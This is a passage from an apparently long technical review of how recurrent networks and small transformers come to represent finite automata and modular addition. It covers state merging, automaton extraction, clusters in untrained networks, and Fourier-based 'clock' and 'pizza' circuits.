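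For example, suppose two hidden states are 0.2 apart, so ‖dh(0)‖² = 0.04, the average sensitivity is 0.01, and the two rates are equal. The outputs in this experiment were the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so opposite answers have a squared difference of 2.

| Correct outputs | N | A_high | A_low² | Final ‖dh‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10 | 0.04 - 0.10 = -0.06 | 0 | 0 (the pair merges) |
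| Always the same | 2 | 0.04 - 0.02 = 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Always opposite | 10 | -0.06 | 20 | 4.44 |

With two continuations, the distance shrinks only from 0.2 to about 0.14. More continuations favour merging because all of them act on the hidden states, while each output function handles only one and so changes slowly. The value 4.44 indicates that the pair moves apart, but it is not a realistic prediction because the linear approximation holds only for nearby states.

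This model does not explain why the tree appears first, because pairs that require the same outputs never move apart in it. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore analysed a second version, in which the two hidden states can drift at different speeds. A longer history passes through the recurrent weights more often, so a change in those weights should move its hidden state faster. In this version, the hidden states of two histories of different lengths can separate before they merge. In the trained network, pairs with a larger difference in length also moved apart before merging more often. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers were not just a side effect of all the states shrinking together.

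### Which states merge

All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged were compatible, meaning that both histories required the same output after every possible continuation. For parity, this adds little to knowing that the network had fitted its training data, since histories of different parity require different outputs immediately. Which compatible pairs merged is more informative.

Small initial weights reduce differences between histories by some average factor G < 1 at each step. The merger condition then becomes, roughly,

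C < N × G^(n-m)

where m is the length of the shorter history, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In this experiment n is 0. If G is 0.5, the right-hand side doubles with each extra symbol in the histories for a given N, so long histories should merge more easily than short ones. Van Rossem and Saxe indeed saw mergers only when the shorter history exceeded a certain length. Even then, some compatible pairs stayed apart, possibly because their hidden states never came close to each other.

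The finite automaton that training produced therefore had many redundant states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard procedure that merges all states that no further input can distinguish, reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

The condition also implies that merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of length 100 rose from 50% (chance) to 100% across a sharp boundary. The theory predicts the direction of both effects but not where the boundary lies, because C is unknown.

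### Random automata and a transformer

Parity could be a special case, so van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on randomly generated automata with one to seven states and got similar results. The results were also similar for parity with tanh units instead of ReLU, and with an artificial jump in the output function.

In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network, but the hidden states showed no clear merging. On modular addition, the number of distinct hidden states kept rising. This evidence is weaker than that from recurrent networks because the counts depend heavily on the merging threshold. With a much larger or smaller threshold, the method found either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.

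There is also less reason to expect an automaton in a transformer. When two histories lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, the network applies the same function at every later step, so their states remain identical as long as the later inputs are the same. Merged attention patterns in a transformer do not create this kind of recurrent loop.

### Recovering seven known automata

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis also start with a tree of histories, but their algorithm does the merging after training. Researchers have clustered hidden states to extract automata since the early 1990s, and *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) adapts the idea to automata that write an output string. Merrill and Tsilivis proceed in three steps:

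1. Run the trained network on a sample of strings and build a tree with one state for each prefix. Label each state with the network's decision to accept or reject that prefix, and store the hidden state.
2. Merge two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden states is above 1 - κ, where κ is usually 0.01. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.
3. Minimise the result with Hopcroft's algorithm.

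For the language that consists of "ab" repeated any number of times, a tree built from the string "abab" has states for the empty string, "a", "ab", "aba" and "abab". If the hidden states after "ab" and "abab" are almost parallel, and so are those after "a" and "aba", merging each pair creates a loop. The automaton then accepts "ababab", which was not in the tree. Minimisation alone could not add this string, because it never changes which strings an automaton accepts.

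Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark in which each language is a set of strings of a's and b's. They trained tanh networks with 100 units on 100,000 strings of length 100, and all the networks reached 100% accuracy on longer strings. The tree needed far less data, and the table gives the results with 300 strings of length 10, averaged over five samples. The state counts exclude the error state, which a string enters once no continuation can make it acceptable.

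| Language | Strings it contains | States in smallest automaton | Accuracy of extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | "ab" repeated | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | An odd number of a's must be followed by an even number of b's | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | No "aaa" anywhere | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | Even numbers of both a's and b's | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | Numbers of a's and b's equal modulo 3 | 3 | 100% |
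| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, any number of each | 4 | 99.62% |

For language 7, three of the five samples produced exactly the right automaton. A simpler method, k-means clustering of the hidden states, matched these results on languages 1 to 6 but reached only 57% on language 7.

The extracted automaton depends on the threshold here too. On language 2, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string, while a strict threshold gave a correct automaton with many redundant states. Minimisation, the final step, removes these redundant states however the network arranges its hidden states. The minimised automaton therefore describes the language the network recognises, and only the number of states before minimisation gives information about the hidden states.

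### Training past perfect accuracy

All seven networks reached 100% accuracy within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more epochs and found that extraction became easier. For language 6, they could extract a correct automaton from far fewer strings after 20 epochs than after two. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall during training, with occasional sharp rises. Further training apparently compressed the set of hidden states without changing the networks' answers.

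Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that saturation may be the cause, since the weights of their networks kept growing, and that there may be a link to grokking. Saturation can't fully explain state merger, because states also merged in van Rossem and Saxe's networks, whose ReLU units have no upper limit. The continuity argument could also apply after accuracy is perfect, because the loss can still be above zero, and gradient descent then continues to move the hidden states.

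### Networks with too few states

An older and larger survey found that networks merged automaton states instead of duplicating them. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose minimal automata had up to 14 states. They also trained a decoder to predict the automaton's current state from the network's hidden state. Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but accuracy was not very high and fell as the automata grew.

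Accuracy improved when Michalenko and colleagues combined a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". In one six-state example, two states that both read a run of digits from 4 to 6 occupied the same region of the hidden space. For a language of simple email addresses, the first states to combine were two that read the same kind of letter sequence in different parts of the address.

A minimal automaton needs all its states, so a network that really merges two of them must fail on some strings. Each of these networks was trained on only about 1,000 examples, which may not have included any strings where the difference mattered. Alternatively, the hidden states may have differed in ways the decoders missed. In either case, clusters that correspond to recognisable parts of a language do not establish that a network has learned the exact automaton.

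### Keeping merged states together

A network with the right clusters must also keep its hidden states inside them. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) compared networks on parity, counting modulo 6, and tracking the order of three objects as they change places. They trained the networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The best tanh networks stayed above 90% accuracy at every length on all three tasks. Most affine networks, whose update for each symbol is a linear map plus a constant, failed at shorter lengths.

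Their main theorem explains why. Take an input sequence that returns every state to itself, such as two 1s in parity, and let F(h) = Ah + b be the network's update over the whole sequence. If F leaves the hidden states c₁ and c₂ unchanged, subtracting one equation from the other gives

A(c₁ - c₂) = c₁ - c₂

An error along the line between the two states therefore keeps its full size, and new errors add to it. A tanh network can shrink errors around each state while keeping the states apart, because its slope varies with the hidden state. When Chung and colleagues added a small disturbance to the hidden state, tanh networks reduced it by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps.

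In the affine networks, clusters of hidden states widened as the string got longer. Accuracy typically fell below 90% when the average distance from a hidden state to its cluster's centre was about equal to the smallest distance between centres. Exceptions included a two-layer affine network that tracked three objects for all 1,000 steps. Each result is the best of 81 training runs.

Parity is a weak test of error correction because an affine network can solve it without correcting errors. The network can reflect its hidden state through the midpoint between Even and Odd at every 1. An error then changes sign at each 1 without growing, and the answers stay right if the error started small enough. Several affine networks reached 1,000 symbols on parity but failed on the other tasks. Success on 10,000 symbols of parity therefore does not show that the network of van Rossem and Saxe corrects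 errors. However, ReLU networks can correct errors, since Chung and colleagues found that they also tracked three objects for 1,000 steps.

Failure on long strings doesn't prove that the automaton is missing, either. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied linear recurrent networks with the update

h_t = R(x_t) h_{t-1} + b(x_t)

where R(x_t) is a product of reflections chosen by the input symbol and b(x_t) is an added vector. After training on strings of length 32, these networks failed at length 512 on parity and on several tasks that track one of four or five objects. When Howe set b to zero in the trained networks, without retraining, 18 of 20 exceeded 90% accuracy at length 512. These were networks with the fewest reflections that could solve each task; with more reflections than necessary, the repair usually failed on parity. The reflections had already formed the right automaton,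 and the added vector hid it.

Howe also started some networks from exact solutions built by hand, in which b was zero. Training increased b and ruined the networks' performance on long strings. Gradient descent can therefore move a network either towards or away from a correct automaton if other solutions also fit the training data.

Counting modulo 3 was an exception, since most networks failed at length 512 even without the added vector. Small errors in rotation can cause this kind of failure. If three states are 120° apart and each turn is wrong by 0.2°, the error after 512 turns is over 100°, well past the 60° between a state and the boundary with its neighbour. But other tasks that involve rotations did not drift, and Howe does not explain the difference.

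### Discrete outputs from continuous orbits

Some tasks have discrete states but no single right answer. A hidden Markov model moves at random among finitely many states and at each step emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to reproduce the output statistics of such models. The networks' only input was random noise, and the loss compared batches of their output sequences with batches from the target model.

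When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise in a trained network, the hidden state settled at the same point wherever it started, so the network did not have a separate stable point for each state of the target. With noise, the hidden state moved around a closed orbit in one direction, and stronger noise made the orbit wider. It moved slowly through regions that were each associated with one dominant output, and quickly between them.

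In the network trained on a two-state model, two sets of three "kick neurons" started these crossings. They were inactive in the slow regions and switched on at the edges, driven by larger groups of units that accumulated the noise. Silencing the kick neurons trapped the hidden state in its current region, while doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Similar interventions on other units left the switching intact.

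A plot of these hidden states would show clusters, but the clusters exist only while noise drives the network. The number of clusters also may not match the number of states in the target model. When the target model had three, four or five states in a chain, the networks formed no additional slow regions and instead changed how the output layer mapped positions on the orbit to outputs. Casey's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to networks that must give a fixed answer despite noise, whereas these networks use noise to produce random outputs.

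### From small tasks to larger ones

Small tasks help researchers find causes because they know the right automaton and can change one training condition at a time. The parity experiments show, for instance, that states can merge without weight decay or added noise. They can't establish how often larger networks meet the conditions for merging, or that a trained network will stay correct beyond the lengths tested.

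A network that succeeds on strings moderately longer than those in training can still fail on longer ones. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), recurrent networks generalised perfectly or almost perfectly on 92.6% of tasks involving languages of infinite strings. In two failures, accuracy was perfect on strings somewhat longer than those in training, then fell to 50%, with the decline starting at length 300 in one case and 345 in the other.

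Larger models also see a much smaller share of their possible hidden states during training. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) traces failures on long texts to hidden states that never occur in training. Training Mamba-2, a family of recurrent language models, for 100 extra steps from more varied starting hidden states was enough to extend good performance to sequences of 32,000 tokens. These results measure text prediction and do not show that the models' hidden states merged.

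The merger condition depends on data that are hard to obtain outside small tasks. N counts only continuations that follow both histories in the training set. With two symbols and a maximum length of ten, all 2,047 strings fit in the training set, so any two histories of the same length share all their continuations. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion strings of length two alone, and most pairs of long passages in ordinary text share few continuations or none.

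## Clusters that appear without training

The hidden states of a recurrent network can form clusters before any training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed this with the Reber grammar, a small automaton that generates strings of letters. Other researchers had trained networks to predict the next letter in these strings and believed that training had produced the clusters they found. Kolen ran an untrained two-unit network with random weights on every Reber string of up to eight letters, and its hidden states still formed clusters, grouped by the last two letters.

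In this grammar, the last two letters determine the automaton's state, so a random network's clusters already match the automaton's states. The network would need only an output layer that labels each cluster correctly. Kolen concluded that clustering, the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks, does not depend on training.

### How shrinking maps produce clusters

When a recurrent network reads symbols from a finite alphabet, each symbol selects one fixed map from the old hidden state to the new one. If the weights are small, every such map is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most some factor C below 1. Two histories that end in the same r symbols go through the same last r maps. For a network of N sigmoid units, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived the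 bound

‖h₁ - h₂‖ ≤ C^r √N

With 16 units and C = 0.5, histories that share their last ten symbols are at most 0.004 apart, whatever came before.

A one-unit linear network that reads zeros and ones shows the effect:

h_t = h_{t-1}/3 + 2x_t/3

If the hidden state starts at h = 0, it always stays between 0 and 1. Reading a 0 maps this range to the interval from 0 to 1/3, and reading a 1 maps it to the interval from 2/3 to 1. No state falls between 1/3 and 2/3, so the last symbol splits the states into two clusters. The symbol before it splits each cluster into two smaller ones.

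| Last two symbols | Range of h | Example with an even number of ones | Example with an odd number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.111 | 00 (h = 0) | 100 (h = 0.074) |
| 10 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 110 (h = 0.296) | 10 (h = 0.222) |
| 01 | 0.667 to 0.778 | 101 (h = 0.741) | 01 (h = 0.667) |
| 11 | 0.889 to 1 | 11 (h = 0.889) | 111 (h = 0.963) |

A hidden state's cluster does not determine the parity of its history, however fine the clusters are. Adding a 1 to the start of a history of n symbols reverses its parity but moves the hidden state by only 2/3^(n+1), so some of the closest hidden states come from histories of opposite parity.

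The hidden state retains the whole history, because its base-3 digits are twice the inputs, most recent first. A sufficiently detailed output layer could memorise the right answer for all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols. If that layer gives each new state the answer of the nearest memorised one, its answer for an eleven-symbol string doesn't depend on the first symbol, and it is wrong for the half of those strings that start with 1.

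Clusters appear only if the contraction is strong enough. In the network h_t = c h_{t-1} + (1 - c) x_t, an input of 0 puts the state between 0 and c, and an input of 1 puts it between 1 - c and 1, so there is a gap between the two intervals only if c is below 1/2. The linear network with W = 1/2 discussed earlier is the borderline case. Kolen suggested that when networks start from small weights, much of their training time passes before the maps of different symbols separate.

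The grammar behind the inputs also affects an untrained network's hidden states. In *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo and Hammer (2003) proved that with small weights the states form fractal clusters, and they bounded the fractal dimension using the entropy of the input source. In the example above, unrestricted strings give a dimension of log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. If the source never produces two ones in a row, the cluster for 11 and smaller clusters at every scale disappear, and the dimension falls to about 0.44. A plot of hidden states can therefore reflect the grammar of the data even when the network has learned nothing about it.

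### What training adds

These clusters can still be useful, since histories with the same recent symbols often continue similarly. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková built predictors from untrained networks by clustering the hidden states and counting which symbols followed each cluster. They compared these predictors with trained networks and with Markov models, which predict from only the last few symbols. In the table, 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for treating all four symbols as equally likely.

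| Data | Best Markov model | Clusters from untrained networks | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuations of a chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Strings whose second half mirrors the first | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

On the laser data, the trained networks did little better than the untrained ones. On the mirrored strings, which require memory of arbitrary length, training closed most of the gap between 0.68 and the best achievable score, about 0.48. Tiňo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every trained network with both simpler predictors before concluding that it learned something.

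### When a partition misleads

Kolen had raised a different objection in *Fool's Gold* (1993). Extraction methods usually group hidden states by distance rather than by whether they produce the same outputs for all future inputs. This grouping fails if nearby states later move apart.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. An observer writes A for numbers in the lowest third of the range, B for the middle third and C for the highest. The rule is deterministic, but 0.1 goes to 0.2, which is still in A, while 0.2 goes to 0.4, which is in B. An automaton with these regions as its states is therefore nondeterministic, with two possible transitions out of A. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because a region 0.001 wide spreads over the whole range within ten steps.

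Kolen found the same behaviour in a network of three tanh units. A thousand hidden states that started in a ball of radius 0.01 gave identical outputs until the seventh step, when some fell on the other side of the output boundary. After 50 steps they had spread over the full range of states the network visits.

The choice of regions can also change how complex a system appears. Suppose a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer regularly records whether it is on the right or the left. The record consists of a run of r's followed by a run of l's of almost the same length. Across all possible speeds, the runs can have any length, so checking that they match requires unlimited memory, such as a stack. The records therefore form a context-free language, one level above the regular languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the same motion produces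 three matching runs. A single stack is not enough to check these, and the language becomes context-sensitive.

This example is a weaker objection to extracting an automaton from a single network, because a point with one fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, which a finite automaton can recognise. The more complex languages appear only when Kolen combines points with different speeds.

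### Checking clusters against known states

Casey's theorem applies to networks that stay correct under noise, which must therefore have separate regions. The chaotic network amplifies small errors, so the theorem does not cover it. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) devised a test of whether a trained network is equivalent to a finite automaton. They start with two regions, the hidden states the network accepts and those it rejects, and split any region in which the same symbol sends points to different regions. If the splitting stops, the regions are the states of an automaton that matches the network exactly. On a computer the state space has to be a finite grid, where splitting always stops, so they used two grids, 200 by 200 and 500 by 500, and checked whether the finer one gave more states.

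The experiments used two-unit networks trained on small samples from the seven Tomita languages. The network for language 1 gave two states on both the coarse and the fine grid. The network for language 2 gave 341 and 881, which suggests that no finite automaton matches it. After 371 epochs, the network for language 4 fitted its training data, but the fine grid gave up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, after the weights had moved by only 0.004, it gave four. The network for language 5 had scattered hidden states with no obvious clusters, yet the fine grid yielded an automaton with seven states. So visible clusters are neither sufficient nor necessary for a finite automaton. The test works only for tiny networks, since a grid with 500 points per axis would have about 10^270 points for 100 units.

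Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, tested the clustering hypothesis, the assumption that hidden states with the same meaning cluster together, on 1,950 trained networks. For each cluster k they computed an ambiguity score,

amb(k) = -Σ p_q log p_q, summed over the automaton's states q

where p_q is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states. A cluster with nine hidden states from Even and one from Odd scores 0.47. In the shrinking network above, each of the four clusters contains equally many even and odd strings of length ten, and so has the worst possible score, 1.

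The results depended heavily on the number of clusters. For regular languages, k-means clustering matched the automaton perfectly in 58% of networks when it had eight clusters per automaton state, but in under 4% when it had one. Another algorithm, mean shift, matched perfectly in 99% of networks, but it sometimes used up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 hidden states, which makes a perfect match almost automatic. For context-free languages, k-means matched perfectly in fewer than 3% of networks, even with eight clusters per state.

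Evidence also suggests that training arranges the clusters to fit the task. Across networks trained on regular languages, ambiguity correlated with accuracy at -0.80. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that ambiguity also fell during training as accuracy rose. There would be no reason to expect this if the clusters came only from the architecture.

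### Random transformers

A similar problem has appeared with sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large collection. A language model then describes what activates each direction, and a score measures how well the description predicts which words in other text activate it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Pythia, a family of open language models, and to copies with random weights. The trained and random versions of the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar scores. The gap was wider in smaller models.

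The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. This suggests that the autoencoders were picking up consistent word vectors that random layers had passed on, much as Kolen's random maps pass on the latest symbols. Trained and random models did differ in the variety of words each direction responded to. This variety grew in the later layers of trained models, while directions in random models continued to respond to one word or a few.

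The autoencoder used to measure structure also needs a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and obtained interpretability scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. But not every method finds structure in untrained models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in three untrained models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The search produced only one feature from 600 candidates, and that feature responded to unrelated words.

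Those studies concern directions, but untrained transformers can also cluster the hidden states themselves. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer with random weights and no feed-forward layers. They proved that, in the limit of many layers, the vectors of two tokens end up either at the same point or at opposite points on a sphere. A stored bit would also appear as two opposite points. Training may undo such clustering, the subject of *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026), so a trained model could have fewer clusters than an untrained one.

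### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests of whether a network's clusters are the states of an automaton. The table applies them to two networks treated as parity machines: the shrinking network above, with its memorised answers, and the earlier one-unit tanh network. In the tanh network, s_t is 1 for a zero and -1 for a one. In the last row, two states belong to the same cluster if a chain of states connects them with no gap larger than the threshold.

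| Test | h_t = h_{t-1}/3 + 2x_t/3 | h_t = tanh(3 s_t h_{t-1}) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the clusters absent without training? | No, small random weights can produce them | Yes, with a small weight the state fades to zero |
| Do histories in one cluster agree on all futures? | No, 11 and 111 share a cluster | Yes |
| Does the network recover from small disturbances? | Yes, but it also forgets large ones | Yes, and large ones persist |
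| Is it right on strings longer than ten symbols? | 50% at length eleven | Yes, at any length |
| Does the number of clusters survive a change of threshold? | No: 2, 4 and 8 clusters at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02 | Yes: 2 clusters from 0.01 to 1.9 |

An untrained baseline should use the same architecture, inputs and analysis. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network's activations and 0.581 on an untrained network's, so its performance could not be credited to training. The scale of the random weights also matters, because it determines whether a recurrent network's maps shrink distances. Heap and colleagues found that random weights matched to the trained model's scale gave results closer to the trained model's than its original starting weights did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends further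 baselines, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a partly trained version.

Experiments cannot test every possible continuation of a string, so researchers can instead check that all hidden states in a cluster give the same output and that each input symbol moves them to the same next cluster. Testing a sample of strings can show that this condition fails but cannot prove that it holds, because an untested hidden state near a boundary may violate it.

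Recovery from small disturbances is not enough to show that clusters act as the states of an automaton. In the shrinking network, errors fall by a factor of three at each step, but so does the distance between any two clusters. After any two hidden states receive the same six inputs, they differ by less than 0.002. Experimenters should therefore also move a hidden state into another cluster and check that later outputs change as the automaton predicts. In the tanh network, for example, reversing the sign of h reverses every later answer.

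Testing a network on strings longer than those in its training data reveals memorised answers and slow drift. Muškardin and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 15 symbols and found that ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, as long as the network remained accurate. This is evidence that the clusters persist at those lengths, but the earlier examples of failure after several hundred symbols show that longer tests can still change the conclusion.

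Researchers can check the partition by varying the distance threshold, the number of clusters and the clustering algorithm. The number of clusters should stay the same over a wide range of settings, or the clusters should at least give the same automaton after minimisation. The number need not equal the number of states in the smallest automaton, since a network can hold several copies of one state.

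## Networks trained on modular addition

Researchers have traced how fully trained networks compute modular addition, from input to output. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p - 1 and has to output (a + b) mod p. Each number enters as a separate symbol, usually with a trainable vector (its embedding), so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4. The network computes the answer in a single pass, so errors cannot build up over a long string as they can in a parity network, which repeats one step. The numbers often lie evenly spaced around several circles, rather than forming a few clusters as in parity networks.

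### Adding numbers as angles

For each frequency k, the algorithm places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, and places b at (cos wb, sin wb). Products of these coordinates give the angle of the sum:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb - sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos w(a+b-c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc

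For a fixed c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so an ordinary output layer can compute the score as a weighted sum. Only the products in the first step need a nonlinear operation. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies.

In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the angles of 5 and 4 added up to the angle of 2. The table shows how all seven candidates score at each frequency.

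| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.901 | -0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | -0.223 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | -0.901 | 0.623 | -0.223 | -0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads the next best by only 1 - 0.623 = 0.377, because the neighbours of 2 on the circle also score well. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order, so the wrong answers that do well on one circle do badly on another. With all three, the lead is 3.5. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the scores of 3, 2 and 1.)

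The lead matters because training rewards confidence as well as correctness. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The three frequencies together give the right answer a score of 3 and a probability of 85%, while a single frequency at triple strength gives it the same score but a probability of only 59%.

With a single frequency, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrinks as the modulus grows, and for p = 113 it is about 0.0015. Using five frequencies of equal strength (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) raises the lead to 2.41, because the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

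### The first complete circuit

Those five frequencies come from a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for p = 113. The network fitted those pairs early and generalised to the rest much later, which is an example of grokking. The next section discusses when this happens.

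Nanda and colleagues decomposed each part of the trained network into waves. The embeddings had substantial strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers used five of those six. Ten directions in the last hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for nearly all of the map from that layer to the output scores. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos w(a+b-c) explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

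Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden layer made the network do worse than uniform guessing. These interventions are stronger evidence than the wave patterns alone, because they show that the network uses the waves. The description is still approximate, since a formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 hidden units well but not the other 79.

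*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same product terms in an image generator that receives pictures of a and b and produces a picture of their sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) notes that number embeddings in language models also contain such waves.

### The clock and the pizza

Attention can compute the products by using one number to set the weight on another number's vector. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the attention weights with constants, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before its ReLU layer. The network still learned the task with p = 59.

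Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, and the new one the pizza. The pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

cos(w(a-b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. To find the right slice, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| - |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units can compute them, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). The resulting score is approximately

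|cos(w(a-b)/2)| × cos w(a+b-c)

The first factor weakens the pizza algorithm when the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network cannot tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but the factor is still small for near-opposites. For p = 7 and k = 1, it is 0.901 for 5 + 4 and only 0.223 for 5 + 1, which cuts the right answer's lead from 0.34 to 0.08.

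Using several frequencies compensates for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. For any two different numbers modulo 7, the factors at k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.901, 0.623 and 0.223 in some order. Zhong and colleagues saw the effect when they kept only some of the circles in the trained network's embeddings. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. With one circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a - b, as the formula predicts. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

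In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on a - b in this way. Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

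Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34.31% passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Others had embeddings along a line, or along looping shapes similar to Lissajous curves. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other produces such curves, so some of these networks may have used the same waves as the circular ones, in a mixture that the test missed. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular networks' algorithms for later study.

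### How hidden units combine

A single hidden unit gives a poor score even when its frequency is right. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how many units together give a good one. They trained a network with 512 ReLU units on all pairs for p = 23, with no trainable embedding. Each unit settled on one frequency, and its input had the form

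cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where the phase φ differed from unit to unit. The weight from the unit to answer c followed cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the phase.

The doubled phase makes sense if squaring replaces ReLU, which simplifies the algebra. The unit's contribution to the score of c is then proportional to

cos²(w(a-b)/2) × [cos w(a+b-c) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets is independent of φ. He and colleagues found that the phases at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the other two terms nearly cancel when the output layer adds up the units.

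The factor in front still depends on a - b. If the network uses every frequency equally, this factor creates false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the relative scores are 2.5 for the correct answer, 2, 0.75 for each false peak, 3 and 1 (2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7), and -1 for the rest. The correct answer still scores highest, and larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as desired.

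Results from replacing the activation function after training support this explanation. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts should cancel across the phases. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used x or x³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers.

This network used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer for p = 113 used five of 56. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had already given an exact solution that uses every frequency for a similar simple network. Networks trained on modular addition therefore do not always use only a few frequencies overall, although each unit is commonly restricted to one.

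### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

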